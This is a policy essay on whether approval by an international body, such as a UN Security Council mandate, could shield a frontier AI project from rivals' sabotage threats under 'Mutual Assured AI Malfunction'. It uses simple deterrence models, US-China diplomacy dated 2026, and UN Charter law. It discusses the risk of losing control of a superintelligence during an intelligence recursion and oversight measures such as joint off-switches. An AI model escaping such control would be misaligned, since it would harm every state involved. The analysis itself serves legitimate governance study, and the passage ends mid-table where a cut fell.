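# Multilateral authorization as a way to exempt an AI project from deterrent threats

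## Threats against AI projects and what an exemption from them would be

Multilateral authorization of an AI project would be a formal decision by an international body that one named project may proceed on stated terms. The body might be the UN Security Council, a treaty organization, or a consortium of states that builds the system jointly. Some strategists expect powerful states to threaten to sabotage, or even attack, any foreign AI project that could give its owner decisive power over them. If approval by a suitable body led those states to drop their threats against one project, that project could go ahead without setting off a conflict. No AI project has such an authorization today, so the case for it rests on proposals and on the record of nuclear programs.

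The projects at issue are frontier projects, which aim to build AI systems more capable than any now in use. The most capable of these systems would be superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks.

### Why a state would threaten a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains why a government may fear that a hostile country's frontier AI project will succeed. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared in March 2025. They argue that superintelligence would give a state more than one new weapon, because the state could use it to speed up all later military invention. The state might gain what they call subnuclear dominance, the ability to subdue its adversaries while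 nuclear deterrence stayed intact. A greater advantage would be a "strategic monopoly", in which the state could locate every enemy submarine and mobile launcher, or shoot down every missile. It would then no longer need to fear nuclear retaliation and could dictate terms to everyone else.

The same government can also fear that the owner will lose control of the project, especially through an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors through fully autonomous research. In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, the owner makes 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, which in theory provides the labor of a million researchers working nonstop. Even if research sped up only tenfold overall, a decade of progress would fit into a year. Nobody could safely test the later stages in advance, and Hendrycks and colleagues regard loss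 of control as the likely result of a recursion at full speed. The damage would extend beyond the owner's borders. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the paper, add that even the owner's allies would have good reason for alarm.

Recursion also increases the fear of domination. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two of those critics, point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, and a lead of a few months would hardly justify an attack in ordinary times. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state that automated its research might turn that short lead into one no rival could close.

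A rival's fears of an accident and of conquest need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. If engineers in one country found a reliable way to control a recursion, a rival could worry less about an accident but would have more reason to fear conquest, because that country would have a working tool. Giving the rival access to the finished system would ease its fear of conquest but would not reduce the risk of an accident during development. Assurances of goodwill help little with either fear. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. An approval scheme meant to calm a rival therefore has to address both fears.

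### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A deterrent threat is a declared or understood readiness to disable a rival's AI project if it goes ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, and they expect similar threats to become general among AI powers. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither nuclear superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is complete. Their possible responses form an escalation ladder from spying to covert sabotage, open sabotage, physical attack and finally wider hostilities.

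On this view, the situation arises by default, whether or not anybody adopts it as a policy. Large AI projects are hard to hide and harder to defend, and powerful states already have the means to damage them. It would require no treaty, only that each state recognize the position it is in.

In the MAIM argument, a project becomes a target if *any* rival believes that it poses an unacceptable risk, so a single frightened state with the means to act is enough. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM, as Hendrycks and Khoja stress, works by preemption, with rivals acting on what they think a project is about to become. This leaves room, at least in principle, for an exemption based on terms or information that would change what rivals think.

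Critics doubt that such threats would deter a determined state. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of the dangers critics see in MAIM come from the race to superintelligence itself. They seem right on this narrower point, since the motive for sabotage would exist even if nobody had named it.

Hendrycks and colleagues want rival states to separate destabilizing AI projects from acceptable ones, with the help of inspections, so that a datacenter that only runs consumer services isn't threatened. This is already a kind of exemption, and a relatively easy one, because few people fear what such a datacenter does. Exempting a project that could actually produce superintelligence would be much harder.

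### Where an approved project enters

*Superintelligence Strategy* says very little about the harder case. It rejects what it calls the monopoly strategy, in which one project secures control of advanced AI. Its main target is a proposal from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for a national effort modeled on the Manhattan Project. The paper argues that satellites could easily observe the project's site, that an enemy could easily strike it, and that China would not wait for the project to finish.

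Hendrycks and colleagues give one sentence to the international version of the idea, a "CERN for AI" led by a consortium and named after the European physics laboratory that its member states fund together. They liken it to the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to place atomic energy under an international authority, and note that it has drawn less interest from policymakers. Their argument about hostile rivals concerns the national project, and they do not work out whether it would apply to a consortium that included those rivals. Their table of historical schemes, sorted by strictness, puts the Baruch Plan under "high control" and the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check civilian nuclear programs, under "medium control", the option they recommend throughout.

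The paper's conclusion does allow for an approved project. It describes a possible period in which AI has made countries richer and relations between the powers have eased. In those conditions, a "slow, multilaterally supervised intelligence recursion" could go forward, with a low tolerance for risk and a negotiated sharing of the benefits, and eventually yield a superintelligence. Recursion is the activity that the paper singles out as worth deterring, but here it becomes acceptable because several states supervise it and share the benefits.

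Hendrycks and colleagues hint at how low the tolerance for risk should be by citing the first atomic test. Some Manhattan Project scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues want the tolerance for an AI catastrophe to stay near that figure, and they fear that officials in a race would accept a risk above ten percent. Their sketch of the supervised recursion leaves open who would supervise it, how the supervisors would reach decisions, and what share of the benefits would satisfy a state that had been ready to attack.

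It is also doubtful that supervision, as they picture it, would remove the threat. They list joint off-switches among the things that would make MAIM more stable. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept limits on development without a robust way to detect and stop violations. On this view, rivals would leave an approved project alone while it kept to its terms, but would still be ready to disable it if it broke them.

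Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to push states toward verification first, and verification then to make enforceable agreements possible. In the original paper, too, tensions ease before the supervised recursion takes place. The claim that approval will itself persuade rivals to drop their threats is stronger than what Hendrycks and his co-authors claim, and it needs a separate argument.

### Authorization, exemption and legitimacy

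An **exemption** is a state of affairs in which rivals forgo threats against a project. An **authorization**, the formal decision described at the outset, is one possible way to bring it about. A project may also be exempt because of an alliance with the rival or because it is too weak to worry the rival.

A **rival** is a state that can damage the project and fears what the project's owner could do with it. Since one such state can wreck a project, an exemption that only some rivals honor is partial. An exemption is also partial if a rival rules out physical attack but keeps the option of covert sabotage. A rival would almost certainly go on spying, if only to check that the project was keeping to its terms. Spying is not a threat to disable the project, so it does not end an exemption, though the owner may find it hard to tell a spy from a saboteur.

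**Legitimacy** is the belief among states that a decision deserves acceptance because of who made it and how. A body cannot give itself legitimacy by voting, because other states have to hold that belief. Opinion among them is unsettled. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that most people do not yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to shift until governments can openly justify sabotage as self-defense. They are responding to Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues, who regard the threat of sabotage as the coercive act. An authorization that states respected would presumably strengthen the project's case and make an attack harder to justify. If states thought the vote was rigged, the authorization might have very little effect.

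An AI project can be lawful, approved by an international body, or left alone by rivals. It can meet any one of these conditions without the other two, though people easily confuse them. Some hypothetical cases show the difference.

- **Lawful only.** A company builds an enormous datacenter with every permit that its own country requires, and no treaty forbids the work. No international body has considered the project, and a rival state threatens to disable it.
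- **Approved only.** A consortium of twelve governments votes for a training run in a country whose own legislature has banned such runs. A powerful state outside the consortium goes on threatening the site.
- **Left alone only.** A government starts a project in breach of a treaty and asks nobody's approval. Its rivals find out, conclude that the project is years behind their own, and do nothing.

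If the rivals in the last case had not found out about the project, it would have been safe for a while but not exempt, because a state cannot forgo threatening a project it does not know about.

### The position in December 2026

No international body has the power to authorize a frontier AI project. The UN Security Council has debated AI but has not taken on this role, and no treaty requires states to ask permission before they build frontier AI.

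The United States and China have begun to establish a line of communication on AI. In September 2026, officials from the two countries discussed AI during trade talks, the first such dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, the two governments agreed to a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to a channel for messages about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The name is misleading because the US government has used "Super Intelligence" for all AI since September, so the dialogue is not a forum on superintelligence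 in the narrow sense. The White House said that both sides had agreed to the term, but the Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), uses "artificial intelligence".

The next round was due in November. Ahead of a summit in Shenzhen that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Berkowitz had noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would warrant a message. Two days before the leaders met, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

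President Trump and Xi met on November 19. The next day, Bessent announced that both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. It reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention a military understanding. Neither account mentions a separate session of the AI dialogue or a channel in operation. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military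 AI* (2026).

The United States and China are still far from agreeing to an exemption. An incident channel could help with the fear of an accident, because one government could warn the other that a system had gone wrong, but it does not address the fear of domination. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead over China, and that the military understanding had nothing to do with that competition. The leaders do not accept a limit on what their countries may build, or promise to leave each other's projects alone, in either account. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

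Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027 and wants to use it to reach a wider agreement on AI. On November 30, 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, in which Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The independent checks come closest to authorization, since a body that approved projects would need some way to inspect them. But the proposal does not include a power to approve or refuse particular projects, and the other G20 members have yet to negotiate it.

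## How authorization is supposed to reduce a rival's reason to threaten

An authorization cannot stop a missile or a piece of malware. If it protects a project at all, it does so by changing what a rival government expects to gain or lose by attacking. The argument for it therefore starts from the premise that governments weigh such things, at least roughly, before they threaten anyone. It then needs at least one of four further premises:

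- Approval makes an attack cost more, politically and legally.
- Approval shows that the owner's aims are limited, because an owner bent on domination would not put up with the conditions.
- Approval comes with real control for the rivals, so that the owner cannot turn the system on them even if it wants to.
- Approval gives the rivals a share of the gains, which they would lose by wrecking the project.

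*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to superintelligence, argues that a state that joins the race runs a significant risk of great power war unless its adversaries fail to grasp what superintelligence means, do not know about the project, or think they can win the race themselves. To add a fourth exception, authorization would have to keep that risk low even when rivals understand the stakes, know about the project, and expect to lose.

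### The rival's choice in a simple model

Suppose a rival believes that the project will succeed if everybody leaves it alone. Call *q* the chance that the owner then uses the finished system against the rival, *V* the loss the rival would suffer in that case, and *b* the benefit it would receive otherwise. Leaving the project alone is worth (1 − q)b − qV to the rival. An attack costs *c* and has a chance *s* of working. If it works, the project disappears, and the possible loss and the possible benefit disappear with it. If it fails, the rival faces the same prospects as before and has paid c for nothing. So the rival does better by attacking if

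s(qV − (1 − q)b) > c

The left side is the expected harm an attack would prevent minus the benefits it would forfeit, and the right side is the cost of attacking. The cost channel is meant to raise c, and sharing the gains is meant to raise b. Signals and shared control are both meant to change q, the first through the rival's beliefs about the owner's intentions and the second through what the owner can do.

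If s = 0.5, V = 1000, q = 0.1, b = 20 and c = 10, the left side is 41, about four times c, so the rival attacks. These numbers are only illustrative, and the units are arbitrary.

| Change from the starting case | Left side | Cost c | Does the rival attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 41 | 10 | Yes |
| Cost of attacking rises to 30 | 41 | 30 | Yes |
| Chance of hostile use falls to 0.03 | 5.3 | 10 | No |
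| Rival's benefit rises to 90 | 9.5 | 10 | No |
| Cost rises to 30 and benefit to 45 | 29.75 | 30 | No |

In this example, cutting the chance of hostile use (q) from ten percent to three prevents an attack, but tripling the cost of an attack does not, because V is much larger than the other terms. Each percentage point of q is worth about 5 units on the left side, so adding 20 to the cost of an attack has only the same effect as lowering q by four points.

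Other inputs would reverse this lesson. If attacks worked only one time in five, the left side of the starting case would be 16.4. The rival would still attack at a cost of 10, but raising the cost to 30 would now be enough to stop it. The same happens if V is 500 instead of 1000, which makes the left side 16. But if the rival thinks it stands to lose 10,000, a three percent chance of hostile use still leaves the left side at about 140, and the owner would have to bring q below 0.4 percent to deter an attack. A government that sees its survival at stake may well estimate its losses that high, in which case even quite good reassurance fails.

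With the starting values for V and b, the rival in the model has no reason to threaten the project once q drops below about two percent. It then expects to gain from the project on balance, so it would not attack even if it could do so without losses and was certain to succeed. This would be the most secure kind of exemption because it would not depend on the rival's fear of the consequences.

### The price of attacking an approved project

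The idea that an international body's approval carries weight of its own goes back to political scientist Inis Claude's *Collective Legitimization as a Political Function of the United Nations* (1966). Claude observed that states had come to use the UN as "a dispenser of politically significant approval and disapproval" of their claims and actions. A vote can therefore matter politically even where no court would enforce it.

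It is less obvious why a strong state should care about authorization. Erik Voeten (2005), in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force*, notes that since the Gulf War of 1990–91 states have behaved as if going to war without the Security Council's approval would harm them. He doubts that law or morality explains this. He argues that governments and citizens want political reassurance about the consequences of a military adventure, and that the Council's decisions help other states coordinate on when to resist American power.

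Alexander Thompson's *Coercion Through IOs* (2006) describes how approval might have this effect on the public abroad. Most people know little about a foreign crisis and have no reason to study it, so they look for a shortcut, and the endorsement of a body whose members disagree about most things is a good one. In a January 2003 poll, two-thirds of Canadians said they would believe the UN over the Bush administration if the two disagreed about Iraq's weapons. Such an endorsement makes it easier at home for foreign leaders who want to support an intervention. Before the Gulf War, the United States obtained twelve Security Council resolutions, the last of which authorized "all necessary means", and almost forty countries contributed personnel. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the Council had not approved, the United States struggled to find help with peacekeeping and reconstruction.

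In the cases Voeten and Thompson discuss, the state that wants to use force seeks approval. Here the AI project would receive the approval, and a state that attacked it would be acting against the body's decision, which ought to be worse for the attacker than simply lacking permission. Approval would also weaken the claim of self-defense that Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to make for sabotage, because a broad group of states would already have examined the project and found it tolerable. All of this seems plausible, but it extrapolates from wars to datacenters and from approved attackers to approved targets, which neither Voeten nor Thompson does.

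A more serious worry is that the effect may be too small. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without explicit Security Council authorization and bore the consequences. A government that expects to lose its independence would presumably accept some difficulty in getting peacekeeping contributions from other states, and in the model this is the rival that still attacks at a cost of 30. Covert sabotage may bring even weaker penalties, because other states can punish an attacker only if they know who it was, and a cyberattack can leave that in doubt.

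Some projects may be refused authorization or never seek it, and attacks on them may become easier to justify once an approved project exists. Authorization could therefore raise c for the approved project and lower it for all the others. The authorizing body's members may want exactly that, but a state outside the arrangement would see it differently.

### Limited aims and who believes in them

Thompson thinks leaders need different information from their citizens. Leaders usually understand the policy well enough but cannot tell what the powerful state intends to do next. Working through an international organization helps them judge this because the process is burdensome. By Thompson's account, the state gives up freedom of action, spends effort on reaching common positions, accepts delay, and submits to scrutiny afterwards. A state with modest aims can accept these burdens, but a more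 aggressive one would find them intolerable, so other governments can learn something about a state's aims from its willingness to go through the process.

How much an authorization signals to a rival depends on which body grants it. A coalition of the willing consists of states that already agree with its leader, so their approval conveys very little and their demands are mild. The Security Council's approval is informative because its members have diverse interests and a permanent member can block it. Approval of a frontier project by the owner's allies would therefore do little to calm a rival, however many allies approved, but approval by a body that might have refused would do more.

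Even so, the theory fits the AI case imperfectly. Thompson says explicitly that the signal reassures third parties, meaning states that are not the target of the coercion. The limits that the Council placed on the United States in 1990 might have reassured Iraq's neighbors, but they gave Iraq no reason to feel safer. A rival that fears an AI project is in a position closer to Iraq's, because it sees itself as the potential victim. It might accept that the project's owner does not intend to harm other states and still expect to be harmed itself.

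Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, raise two further difficulties. They study how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling". The first difficulty, which they call the power shift problem, is that a signal sent today has to be evidence of how the sender will behave once it is vastly stronger. If the prize is big enough, an aggressive government will put up with the scrutiny and delay until it has the system, and then stop pretending to be modest. Accepting such burdens might therefore fail to distinguish modest states from aggressive ones here, even if it would in an ordinary crisis. The second, the type shift problem, is that intentions change, because new people take office and the same people may want different things once dominance is within reach.

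But they also point out that complete reassurance may be unnecessary. A rival might doubt that AI can yield a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to trample others. In effect, q in the model is the product of the probabilities the rival assigns to these three claims. If the rival puts the first two at 50 percent each and the third at 40 percent, q is 10 percent. To lower q to 3 percent, the owner has to reduce the third probability to 12 percent, which is hard but does not require the rival to trust it completely. If the rival were certain that the advantage is real and coming, the third probability would have to fall to 3 percent. A rival may also expect to catch up in time, in which case the reassurance only has to last until it does.

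Signals could plausibly help while the rival is still uncertain about the technology, but they would help less as the project's results removed that uncertainty. This timing is a drawback for an authorization, because the rival would need reassurance most when the system was nearly finished.

### What binds the owner once the system exists

Even if the owner is entirely sincere and everyone knows it, war may still follow, for a reason James Fearon made precise in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so there is always some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. But a commitment problem arises if one side will later have both the power and the motive to break the settlement, because the other side can foresee this and may fight now.

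In Fearon's model of preventive war, state A makes a demand in each period and state B either accepts it or fights. A would win a war with probability p₁ in the first period and with a higher probability p₂ in every later one. Let c_B be B's cost of war and δ the weight, between 0 and 1, that both sides give to the next period relative to the present one. B attacks in the first period if

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

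In words, B attacks if the power it is about to lose is large compared with what a war would cost it. Again only for illustration, suppose that everything in dispute is worth 1 per period, δ is 0.9, the odds are even in the first period and the war cost is 1. B can then expect 4 from fighting at once. If A's chance of winning will rise only to 56 percent, B can get up to 4.06 by keeping the peace, so a bargain is possible. If it will rise to 80 percent, B can get at most 1.9 from peace, so it fights. A cannot prevent this by offering more today, because the 1.9 already assumes that A gives up everything in the first period. B fights because of what A will be able to demand afterwards.

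In Fearon's account, B fears the peace it will have to accept after A has grown stronger. B does not expect an attack, and neither side in this model is greedy or misinformed. Fearon cites Russia before 1914, which might have liked to promise Austria-Hungary that it would not push too hard in the Balkans. Once Russia had become stronger, Austria could not have held it to that promise, so there was no point in proposing it.

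Superintelligence could be an extreme version of the same shift. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's argument to AI, estimates a more than 50 percent chance that a country which develops superintelligence alone will gain a decisive strategic advantage. By definition, a country with that advantage could ignore the international community, including any treaty it had signed beforehand and the conditions of any authorization, however good they were. Thompson acknowledges in a footnote that international organizations give states more reason not to back out of a commitment but typically cannot solve the commitment problem where powerful states are concerned. His example is the American decision to abandon the UN route before the Iraq war.

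Heavier penalties would not obviously help. Patell and Guest consider public promises, which bind a government because breaking them would make it look bad. They doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States gained from it. Other states normally hold a promise-breaker to account in later dealings, but a dominant state might not need to deal with them. Money pledged as security is no more reliable, since a sum that looks enormous now could look trivial after an AI-driven boom.

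Hendrycks and Khoja claim that states cannot trust a rival's assurances about superintelligence. A defender of authorization can answer that shared control is more than an assurance, which leaves the owner able to do what it promised not to do. Under shared control, people who answer to the rival hold something the system needs to run at all, or to run for a forbidden purpose. The rival still has to trust the arrangement and its own people, but not the owner's good intentions.

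Fearon notes that a rising state may have reason to give away or limit the sources of its new strength to avoid an attack. Under the old European practice of compensation, a state that gained territory was expected to let others make matching gains. Patell and Guest describe a related idea, foreclosure guarantees, which are steps that would make it extremely difficult or impossible for the owner to trample its adversaries. They treat the most ambitious of these as speculative, partly because some depend on technology that does not exist yet.

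However, shared control must still hold once the system is powerful enough to help its host escape that control. If the chips, the power supply and most of the engineers are in one country, that country's government can expel the foreign staff and take over the project. The rival's veto then lasts only as long as the host respects it, and the commitment problem returns. Shared control would be more durable if the host could not finish or operate the system using only the resources on its own territory. A partner that was removed early enough could also still go back to threatening the project, so control during development is worth more than a seat on a board that oversees the finished product.

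The owner also faces a commitment problem, because control over a frontier project is a source of power and sharing it strengthens the rival. Fearon describes how Finland refused in 1939 to cede a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defense of Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use them to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. An American or Chinese government might see a request for joint access to its best models in much the same way, since the rival could copy what it learned, leave the arrangement and build its own system. The transfer has to be big enough to reassure the rival and small enough for the owner to accept, and there may be no transfer that is both.

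### A share of the gains

A rival that expects to profit from a project has a reason to let it finish. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that another country's superintelligence is not in itself unacceptable. If its owner could guarantee not to trample anyone and to share the resulting abundance, that would be very attractive compared with the risk of nuclear war. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggest that benefit sharing and credible non-aggression might move states from mutual threats of sabotage to a verified agreement, but they list this as an open question for research.

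In the model, sharing benefits with the rival can prevent the attack by itself, but the rival's benefit has to rise from 20 to about 89 if everything else stays at its starting value. If approval also raises the cost of an attack to 30, a benefit of 45 is enough.

Those figures assume that the owner keeps its promise to share the profits of superintelligence. It would have to do so just when nobody could force it to, so the commitment problem affects b as well as q. If the rival thinks the owner has only an even chance of keeping the promise, the promised benefit has to double to about 178. Benefits delivered during development would be easier to believe in. A rival could receive computing time, access to current models, or medical and scientific results while it was still able to do damage, and it could judge the owner by what it had delivered so far. But these benefits are small compared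 with what superintelligence might bring, and the owner could stop providing them.

Some governments may also refuse any payment, however large. The model measures money and survival on the same scale, but a ruling party that expects the project's owner to remove it from power will not accept that loss in return for higher living standards for its population, or at least not for any realistic increase. A share of the gains could lead such a government to welcome a project it would already tolerate, but not to accept one it finds intolerable.

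### The fear of lost control

The danger discussed so far is that the owner will use an obedient system however it likes. Another fear is that nobody will control the system. Approval alone does very little to reduce this fear, because it determines only who may build the system. Signals of limited aims do not help either, because even allies who never doubted the owner's aims share this fear.

The model needs another term to take account of this. Let *r* be the chance that the owner loses control and *L* the rival's loss if that happens. The rival then attacks if

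s(qV + rL − (1 − q − r)b) > c

In the earlier case, approval cut q to 3 percent and the rival held back. If the rival also sees a 2 percent chance of lost control, with a loss of 1000, the left side rises from 5.3 to 15.5 and the rival attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race would accept a 10 percent chance, which would raise the left side to 56.3, higher than before any approval. At the risk they prefer, about three in a million, it barely changes. The calculation somewhat overstates the benefit of attacking, because the accident may still happen in another project after the rival destroys this one.

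The terms of the authorization could reduce r. If the body that approves the project can also insist on tests, slow the work down and halt it when something looks wrong, rivals and allies have grounds to worry less. An authorization that only divides up power could even increase the danger if every partner government pressed for early results.

The owner has a stronger incentive to prevent a loss of control than to refrain from domination. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that a technology able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the existence of the state that built it if the technology escaped control. No government gains from such an accident, so the owner has no motive to promise safety now and cause a disaster later. It may still be tempted to cut corners, particularly if it thinks someone else is catching up or if its engineers believe the risk is small. Partners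 who share the danger would want to check the engineers' judgment themselves.

### Whether there is a threat to lift

All of this assumes that rivals would attack, which Wildeford and Delaney doubt in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. A nuclear strike is unmistakable and its sender is easy to identify, whereas AI progress comes in small steps, none of which clearly calls for a response. An attack might also achieve little, because the owner can rebuild a datacenter or move the training run elsewhere, and may in time put the work underground or spread it over many sites. In the model, this means a low s.

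They also think the cost could be enormous. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on a datacenter would be a greater provocation. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. A small chance of escalation is enough to change the result. If an attack carried a 1 percent chance of a war that the rival valued at a loss of 10,000, that would add 100 to c. Since the left side is 41 in the starting case, that case would then end in peace without any authorization.

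States that feared a rival's decisive advantage have resorted to preventive war in the past. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that superintelligence is less likely to provoke one, because policymakers have no concrete experience of it and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. The same dismissal leads states to underestimate the risk of rogue AI. The new dialogue between Washington and Beijing suggests that the dismissal may already be fading, though a government can take the risks of AI seriously without believing that AI is about to end nuclear deterrence.

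Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without precise red lines. They mention that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, that nobody knows exactly where the line is, and that no adversary has taken down the power grid. This is a fair point about ambiguity, but it also supports their critics, because if vague American threats protect the grid, they might protect an American datacenter too. A better reply is that rivals can begin low on the escalation ladder, with covert interference that takes few resources and that the victim may never trace. Threats of such interference are easier to believe than threats of missile strikes, and the political consequences of defying an approval would do least to discourage them.

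If Wildeford and Delaney are right, an owner that accepted foreign inspectors, delays and a division of the profits to protect itself would be guarding against something that was never going to happen. It might have other reasons to accept these terms, above all safety, but it would be odd to justify them by the threat. Domestic opponents could also call the bargain giving in to blackmail, a charge Wildeford and Delaney expect against any American concession to Chinese threats.

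Credibility may also change over time. Barnett and Scher argue that mutual threats of sabotage stay stable only while states can see into each other's projects and disrupt them, and both conditions could lapse as the technology changes. An authorization with inspections would let states see more of each other's projects. That helps build trust, but a rival that knows exactly where the critical machines are also has a better chance of hitting them. In the model, if q is 3 percent and inspections raise s from 0.5 to 1, the left side rises from 5.3 to 10.6, just over the original cost of an attack.

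How much an authorization achieves therefore depends a good deal on which rival the owner is worried about. With the illustrative numbers, terms that cut q from 10 to 3 percent change a rival's decision only if its losses from attacking would be between 5.3 and 41. A rival with more to lose would have left the project alone anyway, and one with less to lose would attack despite the terms. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI program of its own, such as Russia, might turn to preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leader's models. China has a strong program and more trade to protect, so it might calculate differently, and terms that satisfied it could leave Russia as ready to attack as before.

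## What a Security Council mandate could and could not do

Terms that satisfied China but not Russia would leave a project only partly exempt from deterrent threats. This outcome is less likely with a mandate from the UN Security Council, where China, Russia and the United States each hold a veto. A mandate is an authorization by Council resolution, and it cannot pass unless all three at least tolerate it. The Council can also bind every other UN member, and no other existing body combines these two features.

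### The Council's powers

The United Nations Charter gives the Security Council "primary responsibility" for keeping international peace (Article 24), and all UN members agree to accept and carry out its decisions (Article 25). The Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten others that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. A decision on any matter of substance needs nine votes, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members" (Article 27(3)), which gives each permanent member a veto. By long practice, however, an abstention by a permanent member does not block a resolution. A mandate for an AI project could therefore pass and bind China and Russia even if both abstained.

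The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII of the Charter. Before using them, it must determine under Article 39 that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It may then order measures short of force, such as cutting off trade or communications (Article 41), and it may turn to armed force if it thinks those measures would fail (Article 42). Article 103 ranks obligations under the Charter above those under any other treaty, so a state could not cite an alliance to justify ignoring a binding decision.

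How far a resolution binds states depends largely on its verbs. If the Council "endorses" or "welcomes" a project, it gives political support but imposes no duty. If it "recommends" something or "calls upon" states to do it, they come under pressure but may refuse. If it "decides" that states shall do something, Article 25 of the Charter obliges them to comply. If it authorizes force, it lifts the Charter's general ban on force for a stated purpose, as it did for the coalition against Iraq in 1990, but no state has to use force.

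The Council could presumably find that competition over frontier AI is a threat to the peace if its members wanted to. *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), by Security Council Report, an organization that follows the Council's work, describes such determinations as more political than legal and notes that the Council has read "threat to the peace" broadly. In 2014, the Council found that the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security.

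The drafters of a resolution would need to name the danger of conflict over AI as the threat, not the project, because naming the project would give a rival a justification for attacking it. They would have little precedent to follow, since the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* lists the meaning of AI for Article 39 among the questions that the Council has left undeveloped.

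### A permission that no state needs

A Security Council mandate would give an AI project no right that it lacked before, because no general rule of international law forbids frontier AI projects. This differs from authorizing a war, which the Charter otherwise prohibits. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that the only rules limiting a state's armaments are those the state has accepted. The same reasoning would cover datacenters. A neighbor might argue that a reckless project breaches a state's duty to prevent serious harm to others from its territory, but no international court has applied that duty to AI development.

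A mandate's legal value lies in what it forbids other states to do, but existing law already forbids some of the same acts. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bars "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or independence. A missile strike on a foreign datacenter would violate it, and so would an explicit threat to launch one. The most violent deterrent threats that MAIM's proponents describe are therefore already unlawful, unless the state making them can claim self-defense.

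Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". A state that bombed an unfinished AI system would need a very broad reading of these words to claim self-defense. The United States reads them to include an imminent attack, but a training run that might confer dominance in two years is not imminent in any ordinary sense. The attacking state would answer that it might have no later chance to act. A mandate could weaken this answer, because the right lasts only until the Council "has taken measures necessary to maintain international peace and security". A resolution could declare that inspections and the project's other terms were those measures, but a frightened government would still decide for itself whether they were enough.

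The law is least settled on covert cyber operations. According to Security Council Report, France, the United Kingdom and the United States judge a cyber operation by its effects, so one that caused a nuclear meltdown or breached a dam could count as a use of force. Deleting a model's weights or corrupting its training data might cost the owner billions without causing physical damage, and would probably not count as a use of force under this test. China wants states to handle the question "with prudence". Russia sees no consensus on when a cyber operation amounts to an armed attack. UN members have agreed on eleven norms of responsible conduct, including one against damaging critical infrastructure, but these are voluntary.

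Victims of cyber operations have also been cautious in how they describe them to the Council. Iran has written to it several times about past operations, including the Stuxnet malware that hit its nuclear facilities. Security Council Report reviewed Iran's letters and other complaints, and found none in which the victim called such an incident a use of force or an armed attack.

A binding duty not to interfere with a project would change the position as follows.

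| Act against the project | Existing law | What a binding duty would add |
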